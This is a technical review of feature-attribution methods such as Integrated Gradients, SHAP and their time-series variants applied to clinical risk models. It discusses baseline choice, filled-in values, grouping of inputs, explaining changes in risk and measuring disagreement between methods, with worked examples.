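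Matching the baseline to the patient removes differences that the clinician already knows about. In their work on DeepSHAP, Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex received much of the credit when the baseline was the general population. With other older men as the baseline, sex received none, age received less and physical activity received more. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping the training patients by characteristics that nobody can change, such as age and sex, and drawing baselines from the patient's own group. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* similarly compares each person with healthy people within about two years of their age.

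For features the person can't change, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the same values as the case being explained. But matching hides the effect of the matched features. If the model relies too heavily on age, for example, attributions relative to people of the same age won't reveal it.

For bedside monitoring, the patient's own earlier window is a suitable baseline. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeltaSHAP* that a sepsis risk of 40% is good news for a patient who was at 70% and bad news for one who was at 10%. The attribution method SWING also uses the preceding window. However, this baseline hides long-standing problems. If the systolic pressure was 85 in both windows, it gets no attribution, even if it is the main reason for the high risk.

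### Values that equal the baseline

IG gives an attribution of 0 to any cell that equals its baseline value. Baseline Shapley does too, because switching the cell from the baseline value to the patient's value changes nothing. This is a problem when the baseline is a normal value and a normal value is itself a warning sign.

A patient who is bleeding usually has a fast heart rate. If the pressure has dropped to 80 but the heart rate is still 75, perhaps because the patient takes beta blockers, the normal rate may be a sign that the body isn't compensating. Suppose a model has learned this and gives the following log-odds of death:

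| Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 120 | −2.5 |
| 110 | 80 | −1.0 |
| 75 (the patient) | 80 | −0.5 |

If the baseline is the healthy values in the top row, blood pressure gets the whole +2.0 and heart rate gets 0. If the baseline is the patient with a fast heart rate, heart rate gets +0.5 and blood pressure gets 0. Only the second comparison shows that the model treats the normal heart rate as dangerous.

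Geiger and colleagues describe a similar failure with manometry, which records pressure waves in the gullet. In some diseases the waves are absent, so the diseased regions contain low values. An all-zero baseline nearly matches these values and suppresses the attribution there. According to Ancona and colleagues, the difficulty arises because a baseline must itself be a valid input, so a real measurement that equals it looks the same as a placeholder for a missing one.

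Averaging attributions over many baselines helps, since few of them will have a heart rate of exactly 75. In an image classifier, Chen and colleagues found that a single black baseline gave black pixels little credit even when they were visibly important, while 1,000 random training images gave them much more. The bias also appeared with IG. But in a linear model, a value equal to the average of the baselines still gets zero credit, because the positive and negative differences cancel.

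### Filled-in values and missingness flags

A forward-filled lactate of 4.0 is the same number as a measured one, so attribution methods credit both in the same way. Suppose the laboratory measures 4.0 at hour 8 and doesn't test again until hour 30. The hourly grid contains one measurement and 21 copies. If each of the 22 cells gets +0.02, a heat map shows a faint stripe lasting most of a day, although the whole +0.44 comes from one blood test.

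With IG, the analyst can add up the 22 attributions. If all the copies have the same baseline value, they move together along the path, and by the chain rule their attributions sum to what one shared lactate input would receive. Shapley values don't have this property. For the product a₁a₂b, with every input going from 0 to 1, a₁ and a₂ get 1/3 each as separate players, or 2/3 in total, but 1/2 if they are merged into one player. For SHAP, it is therefore better to treat each measurement and its copies as a single player, which also rules out grids in which a copy differs from its original.

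If preprocessing filled the cells before the first measurement with a preset normal value, an attribution to them describes the network's response to the filling rule, not to anything measured in the patient's blood. Using the same preset values in the baseline gives these cells zero attribution.

Missingness flags receive their own attributions. If the lactate value gets +0.3 and its flag gets +0.2, the test result raised the log-odds by 0.3 and the fact that someone ordered the test raised them by 0.2. A table that adds the two together, or leaves out the flags, hides how much of the prediction reflects a clinician's concern rather than the patient's measured condition.

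The baseline for the measurement flags needs as much thought as the baseline for the values. Averaging the flags doesn't work well, because a test done once a day has an average hourly flag of about 0.04, while a real patient's flag is always 0 or 1. An alternative is to copy the patient's own flags, as the baseline in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* effectively does by keeping the measurement times fixed. *BiPETE* (2025), a transformer that predicts substance use disorders from health records, similarly uses a baseline that replaces every medical code with a blank but keeps the timing of the patient's visits. With either baseline, the timing itself can't receive credit.

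SHAP can also separate a value from its flag and create a pair that never occurs, such as a newly measured lactate flagged as filled in. Treating the value and its flag as one player prevents this, but SHAP then cannot distinguish the contribution of the test result from that of ordering the test.

Two baselines can separate the effect of which tests were done from the effect of their results, for the record as a whole. Baseline A has preset normal values and all measurement flags at 0, like a patient with no measurements. Baseline B has the same values but the patient's own flags, like a patient whose tests all came back normal. Suppose the model's log-odds are −2.6 for A, −2.2 for B and −0.4 for the patient. The pattern of testing then accounts for +0.4 and the results for +1.8, and the analyst can divide the +1.8 among the variables by using B as the baseline. Changing the results before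 the flags would require a patient with abnormal results but no tests.

Kim and colleagues' DeltaSHAP uses forward filling to represent an absent measurement. To explain an LSTM's latest prediction, it replaces each new measurement with that variable's previous recorded value, which the network would have received if nobody had taken the measurement. Only newly measured variables can therefore receive attribution. Filling with zeros instead reduced the method's main faithfulness score on MIMIC-III from 22.58 to 8.49, although the test also removed values by forward filling.

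Static variables such as age raise a similar problem if the grid repeats them every hour. Treating the 48 copies of age as separate players in SHAP creates inputs in which the same patient is 40 at one hour and 74 at another. The analyst should treat age as one player in SHAP and add up its 48 attributions in IG.

### Impossible patients between the baseline and the input

Suppose the baseline blood pressure is 130/90 and the patient's is 85/50. A SHAP coalition that combines the patient's systolic pressure with the baseline's diastolic pressure has a reading of 85/90, which no living patient has, because the diastolic is above the systolic. IG's halfway point is 107.5/70, an ordinary reading. Systolic pressure exceeds diastolic by 40 at the baseline and by 35 for the patient, and the difference stays between these values along IG's straight path. IG therefore can't put diastolic above systolic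 unless one of the endpoints already does. Sundararajan and Najmi likewise note that Baseline Shapley tends to construct less realistic inputs than IG.

Points on the IG path can violate nonlinear relationships between measurements. For example, blood pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate are linked by a logarithmic equation. If the baseline has a pH of 7.40, carbon dioxide of 40 mmHg and bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L, and the patient has 7.10, 20 and 6, the pH halfway along the path is 7.25, but the equation gives 7.32 for the halfway carbon dioxide and bicarbonate. A SHAP coalition that includes only the patient's pH has a much larger error, because it combines 7.10 with the baseline carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, which correspond to a pH of 7.40.

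IG can also produce unrealistic time series when it interpolates between two patients. If the baseline patient's heart rate peaks at hour 10 and the explained patient's at hour 30, the series halfway between them has two half-sized peaks and resembles neither patient. Geiger and colleagues make the same objection to using random training images as baselines, since blending two realistic images may produce an unrealistic one.

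*TIMING* tries to keep IG closer to real data by holding random stretches of the series at their true values while the rest moves from zero to its true values. Completeness in its usual form can then fail. Take f = x₁x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. When both move together, each gets 1/2, but when one is held at 1, the other gets 1. If the other input is held in half the runs where a given input moves, each input averages 0.75 over the runs where it moves. The attributions then total 1.5, although the output rises by only 1.

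Grouping systolic and diastolic pressure as one player in SHAP removes the impossible readings, but the two pressures no longer receive separate attributions. Conditional value functions also avoid these readings but can assign attribution to inputs that the model ignores. Impossible inputs do no harm if the network's output for them is sensible, so it helps to count how many mixed grids break a known rule and check whether the attributions change after grouping.

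### A procedure

The model's output for the baseline is a useful check on whether the comparison makes sense. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. They tested this only on synthetic data, and the idea doesn't transfer easily to risk models. In a population where 13% of patients die, someone with a predicted risk of 50% is gravely ill, so that risk isn't a neutral reference. The idea works better with an alarm threshold. If the hospital's alarm sounds at 20%, attributions from a baseline with a predicted risk of 20% show what took the patient past it.

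A workable procedure is:

1. Write down the question, such as "Why is this patient's risk 40% rather than the 10% of similar patients?"
2. Choose a baseline value for every column, including flags, categories and static variables. Use the same baseline for IG and SHAP.
3. Run the model on the baseline. If a supposedly healthy patient gets a risk of 60%, the network isn't treating that grid as healthy, and the comparison won't answer the question.
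4. If the baseline is a sample of patients, redraw it several times and enlarge it until the leading attributions stay the same.
5. Repeat the analysis with a second defensible baseline, and report which variables change sign or drop out of the top ranks.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, ran IG on 4,000 samples with an all-zero baseline and again with random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. Changing the baseline can change the results substantially. For *XOmiVAE*, a cancer classifier that uses gene data, only 25 of the top 50 breast cancer genes were the same when the baseline was switched from a random training sample to normal breast tissue.

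When attributions change with the baseline, the interpretation depends on whether both baselines were chosen to answer the same question. Comparisons with random patients and with normal tissue answer different questions, so they will likely highlight different genes. The population mean and median, however, both approximate a typical patient. If a variable's attribution changes sign between them, it is too fragile to show to a clinician.

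## Attributing a prediction to time steps

Even with a well-chosen baseline, an analyst gets thousands of attributions for each prediction, too many for anyone to read. A clinician wants a shorter explanation, such as "the fall in blood pressure since midnight". To produce one, the analyst has to add up, group or compare attributions, and these steps can also change the explanation.

### Fourteen methods on two patients

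Yadav and Subbian tested 14 attribution methods on a model that predicts, every five minutes, whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. Circulatory failure here means a lactate above 2 mmol/L and either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a vasoactive drug. The model is a small transformer trained on HiRID. It relates time steps to each other directly, and a mask stops each prediction from using later steps.

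The study compared attribution maps for neighbouring predictions in two patients who had complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure. The predictions were at steps 199 and 200 for one patient and steps 1,099 and 1,100 for the other. The maps from IG, GradientSHAP and several other methods changed sharply between neighbouring steps, although these were only five minutes apart. The gradient and SHAP methods also gave most of the attribution to the current step and almost none to earlier ones, so the maps revealed little about what had led up to the failure.

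Methods that change one cell at a time gave maps resembling random noise. Yadav and Subbian add that some of these methods let measurements taken after a prediction influence its attributions. With this model, a prediction at step 200 can't depend on step 201, so by the dummy axiom every later cell should get exactly 0. A nonzero value suggests an error in the set-up, such as explaining a sum of predictions instead of a single one.

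Yadav and Subbian prefer two methods, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, that learn a mask showing which cells of the grid matter. Their maps were smoother, and the values rose as the failure approached. However, DynaMask optimises for smoothness, so a smooth map is not evidence that the model responds smoothly. If a dangerously high potassium result arrives, the predicted risk may jump, and a faithful map should change just as abruptly. The comparison is also uneven, because the mask methods produce one map for the whole stay, whereas IG and GradientSHAP produce a new one for each prediction. The evidence consists of heat maps from two patients, judged by eye.

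### Is recency a fault of the method or a fact about the model?

Attribution maps for neighbouring predictions can differ sharply even when both are correct. Suppose a model's log-odds depend only on the current blood pressure. For the prediction at step 199, all the attribution goes to the cell for step 199, and for the prediction at step 200, it all goes to the cell for step 200. The maps share no highlighted cell, although the model works the same way both times. It is better to align the maps by how long before the prediction each measurement was taken, or to compare each variable's attributions summed over time.

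The weight on the current step may also be correct. In a forward-filled grid, the current row holds the latest value of every variable measured so far, and circulatory failure is defined by lactate, blood pressure and drugs, so a network could predict it quite well from that row alone. To check this, an analyst can replace everything more than an hour old with baseline values and rerun the model. If the risk barely changes, the network makes little use of the older data, and a nearly empty map is accurate. Yadav and Subbian did not report such a test.

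It's also unclear what the model was predicting at the chosen steps. The paper describes these steps as circulatory failure but elsewhere refers to periods of elevated risk. The task only covers patients who are not yet in failure, so if these patients were already in failure, the maps explain outputs for which the task defines no correct answer.

Researchers first studied the problem in recurrent networks. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues measured saliency in LSTMs (*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2019). Saliency is the absolute value of the plain gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for an early hour contains one factor for every later hour. If the recurrent weights are small enough, most terms in each factor become negligible, leaving one proportional to the forget gate. These factors are below 1, so the product of many of them is close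 to 0 and early measurements appear unimportant.

Their formula also multiplies the gradient by the output gate and the slope of tanh at every hour. This overstates the decay, because an LSTM's memory passes from one hour to the next without going through either. Along that direct path, only the forget gates scale the gradient, so much of it can survive 48 hours if they stay close to 1.

Ismail and colleagues tested how well saliency finds a signal by generating random series of 100 variables and 100 time steps and hiding a block of informative values at a known place. They compared a standard LSTM with a modified one that can look back at all earlier time steps at every step. The map score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

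| Steps with the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM map score | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

When the signal came early, the LSTM's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had not learned to use the signal, so a map that left it out was right about the model. When the signal came in the middle, the LSTM classified almost every series correctly, so it must have used the signal, and yet the map still missed it. That looks like a failure of the attribution method. (The score itself is crude. It compares the size of the gradients with the size of the inputs, so very small gradients score near 0 even if the largest of them are in the right place.)

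The stronger evidence comes from brain scans. People performed a task and then rested, and the networks had to identify the task. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, so the rest period held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the cells that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the cells that the modified network's gradients had picked out lowered it by 6%, so the LSTM relied on the earlier scans more than its own gradients indicated.

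Ismail and colleagues used plain gradients as a proxy for more complex gradient methods, but their result does not transfer directly to IG. If a patient differs from the baseline only at hour 1, completeness requires IG to attribute the whole difference in the model's output to hour 1, however small the gradient is at the patient's own data. When many hours differ, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so IG could still attribute too much to the late hours.

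*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) extended the tests to convolutional networks and transformers, again on synthetic data. Attribution methods generally failed to identify reliably which features mattered at which times. According to the paper, this is mainly because they treat time and variables as a single list of inputs. The proposed alternative, scoring each time step first and then each variable within that step, improved the maps substantially.

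Training also affects whether maps are biased toward late time steps. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reports that the maps of a normally trained LSTM were better when the informative values came late. The same kind of network showed no such bias when trained with a procedure designed to improve gradient maps. An analyst who sees a map emphasize recent time steps therefore can't attribute this to the method or the model without testing that particular model.

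### Making SHAP affordable

A more basic problem with SHAP on long series is that it needs too many model runs. The usual solution is to reduce the number of players, which are the inputs or groups of inputs that receive attributions.

TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues built on KernelSHAP, can treat three kinds of thing as players. To score variables, it replaces a variable's whole history with its training average. To score time steps, it replaces every variable at a given step. Scoring individual cells is harder, because there are so many, so it first pools the distant past:

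1. Split the series into the latest step and everything before it, and compute exact Shapley values for these two players. This takes only four coalitions.
2. If the older part has an absolute value above a threshold (0.025 in their study), move the split one step further back and repeat.
3. Once the older part falls below the threshold, treat it as one player from then on.

TimeSHAP then scores the variables and the remaining time steps and keeps those above a second threshold. A cell becomes its own player only if both its variable and its time step are kept. The other cells of each kept time step form one player, as do the other cells of each kept variable, and all remaining cells form another. In a grid of 60 steps and 10 variables, keeping two steps and three variables reduces 600 cells to 13 players.

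Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a GRU that detects bank fraud. Pooling cut the median series from 138.5 time steps to 14 players. The standard deviation of the attributions over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still very noisy. The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. In one series, the latest event contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. Recurrent networks can therefore retain earlier information, and attributions can reveal it, at least over a few steps.

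Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object in *WindowSHAP* that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least. This is only partly fair, because a single large early effect would keep the older part above the threshold and prevent pooling. But pooling can still hide early effects that cancel. If a high lactate on the first day adds 0.30 to the prediction and a good urine output subtracts 0.29, their sum is 0.01, and TimeSHAP merges two important measurements into one block that appears unimportant.

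WindowSHAP instead divides each variable's history into windows and treats each window as a player. Nayebi and colleagues developed three versions:

- Stationary WindowSHAP uses windows of equal length. With six-hour windows, the 3,648 cells of a 48-hour grid become 608 players. On series of 120 hours, merging ten hours at a time cut the computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP.
- Sliding WindowSHAP moves one window along the series. At each position, every variable has two players, the part inside the window and the part outside. An hour's attribution is the average over the windows that contain it, divided by the window's length.
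- Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with each variable's whole history as one window and halves any window whose value exceeds a threshold. It repeats this until no window exceeds the threshold or there are too many windows.

The sliding version can break completeness. For example, the inputs to f = a₁a₂a₃a₄ could be the values of one variable at four hours, each going from 0 to 1. A one-hour window compares each hour with the other three as a group, so each hour gets 1/2. The four attributions add up to 2, although the output rises by only 1.

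The dynamic version has the same weakness as TimeSHAP's pooling, because it never splits a window in which a rise and a fall in risk cancel. As Nayebi and colleagues write it, the algorithm also compares the signed value with the threshold, so it would not split a window that strongly lowers the risk. Software should use the absolute value instead.

Stationary and Dynamic WindowSHAP divide a window's value equally among its hours. This preserves the total but adds no information about timing. If a six-hour window gets +0.6 because the pressure collapsed in the fifth hour, the map shows +0.1 for every hour. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways of dividing a series, also normalises by segment length to preserve the totals.

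Researchers are still trying out new kinds of players. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) treats a group of variables over a stretch of time, such as heart rate and blood pressure during one night, as a single player. *DynSurvX* (2026) explains predictions of survival time that are repeatedly updated. It arranges the attributions in a hierarchy because scoring every variable at every time jointly takes too much computation to repeat at each update.

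### Grouping changes the answer

Grouping saves computing time, but it can change how much credit SHAP gives a variable. In the earlier product a₁a₂b, where a₁ and a₂ are the same variable at two hours, variable a gets 2/3 from SHAP if its hours are separate players and 1/2 if they are merged, while IG gives it 2/3 in both cases. SHAP's result changes because the output stays at 0 until every player has joined, so the last to join gets the full 1, and a variable with more players is more likely to have the last one.

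With more hours, the effect of grouping grows. Suppose the model multiplies 48 hourly values of a by a single b. This is an extreme case, but it is easy to calculate:

| Players for variable a | Shapley share of a | IG share of a |
|---|---|---|
| 48 separate hours | 98% | 98% |
| Eight six-hour windows | 89% | 98% |
| The whole 48 hours | 50% | 98% |

All the Shapley shares are correct for the set of players used to compute them. When each hour is a separate player, variable a has 48 players and b has one. If each variable is instead a single player, the two are equally necessary and get equal credit.

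Merging the hours of one variable into a single group changes its total attribution only if the model contains interactions that involve at least two of those hours and another variable. The sum a₁b + a₂b has no such interactions, so variable a gets half of the output either way. LSTMs can easily contain them, for example when a reading at hour 10 enters the memory, the same variable at hour 20 affects the forget gate, and another variable at hour 30 affects the output gate.

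Window length is therefore part of the definition of a SHAP attribution, and a study should report it. An analyst should also choose it for a clinical reason, such as the length of a nursing shift, before looking at the results. Summing IG attributions over the same windows makes the two maps easier to compare, but grouping still affects the SHAP attributions.

### Explaining a change in risk

Clinicians monitoring a patient at the bedside often want to know why the predicted risk has changed. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis risk that rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An ordinary attribution of the last prediction explains why the risk is high at 70%, but the clinician wants to know why it fell by 20 percentage points.

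Their solution is a wrapper function. Suppose the model reads a moving window of the most recent rows. For an earlier time T₁ and a later time T₂, they define

g(all rows in either window) = f(window ending at T₂) − f(window ending at T₁).

The output of g is the change in risk, so an ordinary attribution method can explain g as if it were a single prediction. For a method that satisfies linearity, such as IG or SHAP with a fixed baseline, subtracting the attributions at T₁ from those at T₂ gives the same result. Subtraction doesn't work for methods such as DynaMask, which finds its masks by nonlinear optimisation. Kim and colleagues show that subtracting DynaMask's maps gives misleading results.

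If the method also satisfies completeness, the change in the model's output exactly equals the total attribution of new rows, plus the changes in attribution of rows in both windows, minus the total attribution of rows that have dropped out. This is because the attributions at each time add up to the model's output minus the baseline's output, and the baseline's output cancels when one time's total is subtracted from the other's. In the invented example below, the window is three hours long and the attributions are in log-odds.

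| Row | Prediction at hour 3 | Prediction at hour 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 (dropped) | +0.4 | – | −0.4 |
| Hour 2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Hour 3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Hour 4 (new) | – | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +0.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 |

With a baseline output of −2.2, the predicted risk rises from 18% to 25%. The new measurements add 0.5 to the log-odds, and the older ones that remain add 0.3 more than before. Hour 1, which had raised the risk, is no longer in the window, and this offsets part of the increase. Without new measurements that pushed the risk up, it could have fallen only because hour 1 had left the window. A clinician should know that before taking a falling risk as a sign of recovery.

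Kim and colleagues call the change in the remaining rows a "delayed effect". The term can mislead because it need not reflect a delay in the patient's body. An old reading's attribution can change because the reading has moved one place back in the window or because it interacts with a new reading. If a high lactate affects the prediction more once the blood pressure falls, part of the new blood pressure's effect is attributed to the old lactate.

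When an LSTM reads everything since admission, no rows drop out, but the baseline grid grows by one row every hour, which may change the model's output for the baseline. If it does, the analyst has to add that change as a separate term, or the decomposition won't add up to the change in risk.

DeltaSHAP, an earlier method by Kim and colleagues, explains only the effect of the newest measurements. It finds Δ, the change in the model's output when these measurements replace the forward-filled values. It then uses permutation sampling to split Δ among the newly measured variables, and rescales their shares so that they add up to Δ.

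Including only the hour's new measurements saves a great deal of computation. If there are five, they form only 32 coalitions, so the analyst can compute the Shapley values exactly. The rescaling should make no difference, because permutation sampling already satisfies completeness. If the scaling factor is noticeably different from 1, there is probably a bug.

Δ can differ from the change in risk that a clinician sees on the monitor. Suppose the previous prediction was 30%, the current one is 40%, and the model predicts 33% for the current window when the newest values are replaced by carrying the previous ones forward. The displayed risk has risen by 10 percentage points, but DeltaSHAP distributes only 7 of them among the new measurements. The other 3 come from moving the window forward an hour, which drops the first row and adds a row of old values at the end. If there are no new measurements,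 Δ is zero, even if the displayed risk has changed.

### Changing the path: TIMING and SWING

TIMING and SWING keep the gradients of IG but change the path from the baseline to the patient's data. Both methods come from largely the same group as DeltaSHAP, and several of the group's members work at AITRICS, a company active in this field. The methods score well on faithfulness measures that the group developed, so tests by other teams would be useful.

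Apart from the risk of unrealistic series, *TIMING* criticises IG with a zero baseline for scaling every hour by the same factor. If a patient's standardised heart rates are 1, 2 and 3, the halfway point is 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The relationship between the hours never changes, so IG doesn't reveal what happens to the prediction when a pattern over time breaks. TIMING modifies the calculation:

1. At each point α on the path, choose random stretches of the series. The default is 50 stretches of between 10 and 48 time steps.
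2. Keep the chosen stretches at the patient's true values and multiply all the other cells by α.
3. Compute the gradient for every cell that is not being held at its true value.
4. For each cell, average the gradients from the points where it was moving and multiply by the cell's value.

TIMING takes about as much compute as IG because it draws a new set of stretches at each point on the path instead of repeating the whole IG calculation for many sets. Holding whole stretches rather than scattered cells keeps parts of the series intact, but the edges of the stretches can be unrealistic. For example, if the heart rates are 1, 2 and 3, and TIMING holds the first two and halves the last, the steady rise becomes a rise and a fall (1, 2 and 1.5). This is useful for testing whether the model depends on the trend, but the altered series may not describe a realistic patient. TIMING also doesn't satisfy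 completeness, so its attributions can't provide an exact breakdown of a change in risk.

Kim and colleagues introduce SWING in *Delta-XAI*. It addresses a different weakness of a zero baseline, which is that it is unrelated to the patient's own history. SWING uses the window one step before each prediction as the baseline. The path from an old window to a much later one passes through every window in between, each of which is a real stretch of the patient's record.

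Let W₁ and W₂ be the windows for the earlier and later predictions, and let B₁ and B₂ be the windows one step before them. SWING computes

½ × {[IG(B₁ → W₂) − IG(B₁ → W₁)] + [IG(B₂ → W₂) − IG(B₂ → W₁)]},

where each arrow stands for a path through the windows in between. Using both baselines for both predictions ensures that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. With only one baseline per prediction, the baselines' outputs would not cancel.

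Summing each variable's attributions over time simplifies the formula. For predictions at hours 47 and 48, the path from B₁ to W₂ goes through W₁, so subtracting the path from B₁ to W₁ leaves only the step from W₁ to W₂. B₂ is the same window as W₁, so the other bracket leaves that step as well. Each variable's total therefore equals its total under ordinary IG with the previous window as the baseline, and an analyst who needs only these totals for neighbouring predictions can use standard IG software. The attributions for individual hours don't cancel as neatly, because the same position in the window stands for a different hour in W₁ and W₂.

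The path through past windows stays closer to real data than a path from zero, but it still blends windows that are shifted in time. A one-hour spike in heart rate appears one position earlier in each successive window, so the midpoint between two windows contains a longer, milder episode that the patient never had.

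## Measuring a disagreement and finding its cause

Two heat maps of the same patient can look different for many reasons, and a glance doesn't show how large the difference is. An analyst needs to measure how well the maps agree and how much each method's results vary from run to run.

### Measures of agreement

The usual measures of disagreement come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs as a disagreement.

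Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which equals 1 when two explanations match. Four of them compare the k features with the largest absolute attributions:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k that appears in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the fraction that appears in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the fraction that appears in both lists with the same sign.
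- Signed rank agreement is the fraction that appears in both lists with the same position and sign.

The other two compare the order of a whole set of features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

The table gives invented attributions for a patient whose log-odds of death are 1.8 above the baseline.

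| Variable | IG | IG rank | SHAP | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | +0.90 | 1 | +0.80 | 1 |
| Heart rate | +0.50 | 2 | +0.45 | 3 |
| Lactate | +0.30 | 3 | −0.25 | 4 |
| Urea | +0.25 | 4 | +0.55 | 2 |
| Temperature | −0.20 | 5 | +0.15 | 5 |
| Oxygen saturation | +0.05 | 6 | +0.10 | 6 |

With k = 4, both lists contain the same four variables, so feature agreement is 1. Only blood pressure has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. Lactate raises the risk according to IG and lowers it according to SHAP, so sign agreement is 0.75. Over all six variables, the rank correlation is 0.83 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.87. An analyst who reported only feature agreement would miss the disagreement about lactate.

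Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that the attribution values themselves were not comparable across methods. They had in mind methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction and reports its coefficients. But IG and SHAP values are comparable if they use the same baseline and output scale, because both then divide the same total. Half the sum of the absolute differences between their values is the amount the two methods assign differently. In the table, this is 0.70 log-odds, or 39% of the 1.8 total.

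Some agreement arises by chance. If two lists each rank k of d features at random, their expected feature agreement is k/d and their expected rank agreement is 1/d. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three of the seven, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. For the top ten of 3,648 cells, the expected feature agreement by chance is 0.003, so even a modest overlap is informative.

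Measured agreement also depends on the unit of comparison. If IG highlights only heart rate at hour 12 and SHAP highlights only heart rate at hour 13, they agree on the variable but not on the cell (a variable at a given hour), so both levels of agreement are worth reporting. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, reports the agreement between DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP separately for each input channel.

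Rank correlation over a whole clinical grid can mislead, because most of the 3,648 cells have attributions near zero and their order is mostly noise. Two methods that agree on every important cell can therefore have a low correlation. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compared IG, DeepSHAP and four other methods on language tasks, found that in most cases none of them agreed. It also argued that rank correlation doesn't measure the quality of an explanation.

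### How often methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six attribution methods, including IG and KernelSHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed, and they tended to disagree more on datasets with more features. On the two tabular datasets, they disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression.

The experiment closest to a clinical time series used an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. It compared each method's top k = 11 words, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same position in both rankings. This was still above the chance level of about 0.02. IG's rankings correlated more strongly with those of the other gradient methods than with those of KernelSHAP, whose rank correlations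 with other methods were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

These results show that methods often disagree, but the study didn't trace the disagreements to baselines, sampling error or interactions. The paper suggests that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods produce different false explanations. But some of the disagreements may not have involved false explanations, since IG and Shapley values can differ on a simple function such as u·p² even when both are computed exactly.

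### Different methods or different models?

A comparison of attribution methods is only informative if both explain the same model. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, a paper for the MEDINFO 2023 conference, compared SHAP with Deep Taylor decomposition on data from two Australian hospitals. Deep Taylor decomposition passes a prediction back through a neural network layer by layer, using a Taylor approximation at each neuron. One task was to predict whether a ward patient would trigger a "red flag" deterioration alert within eight hours. The paper ranks the features by their attributions across all patients:

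| Rank | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of recorded vital signs |
| 5 | Minimum oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation |

The lists share oxygen saturation and the number of recorded vital signs, so feature agreement is 2/5 = 0.4. Only the number of recorded vital signs has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/5 = 0.2. For the other task, predicting whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days, the lists share only the top feature, so both measures are 0.2.

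The paper fitted three models, a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and a convolutional network, but doesn't state which one SHAP explained. In a longer study by the same group, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), the SHAP list for the boosted trees on the deterioration task has the same five features in the same order as the SHAP column above. That study also notes that Deep Taylor works only on neural networks. The conference paper therefore very probably compared SHAP on trees with Deep Taylor on a network, which mixes a difference between methods with a difference between models.

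The longer study lets us separate the two because it applied both methods to one densely connected network and also applied SHAP to the boosted trees. The agreement values below are calculated from the study's published top-five lists, which come from the first of five training runs.

| Comparison | What differs | Deterioration: feature, rank agreement | Readmission: feature, rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
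| Conference paper: SHAP and Deep Taylor | Method and probably model | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Longer study: SHAP and Deep Taylor on one network | Method | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Longer study: SHAP on the network and on the trees | Model | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |

SHAP and Deep Taylor selected the same five features for deterioration when applied to the same network. The low agreement in the conference paper is therefore weak evidence that the methods themselves conflict. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different kinds of network and the readmission data came from different years.

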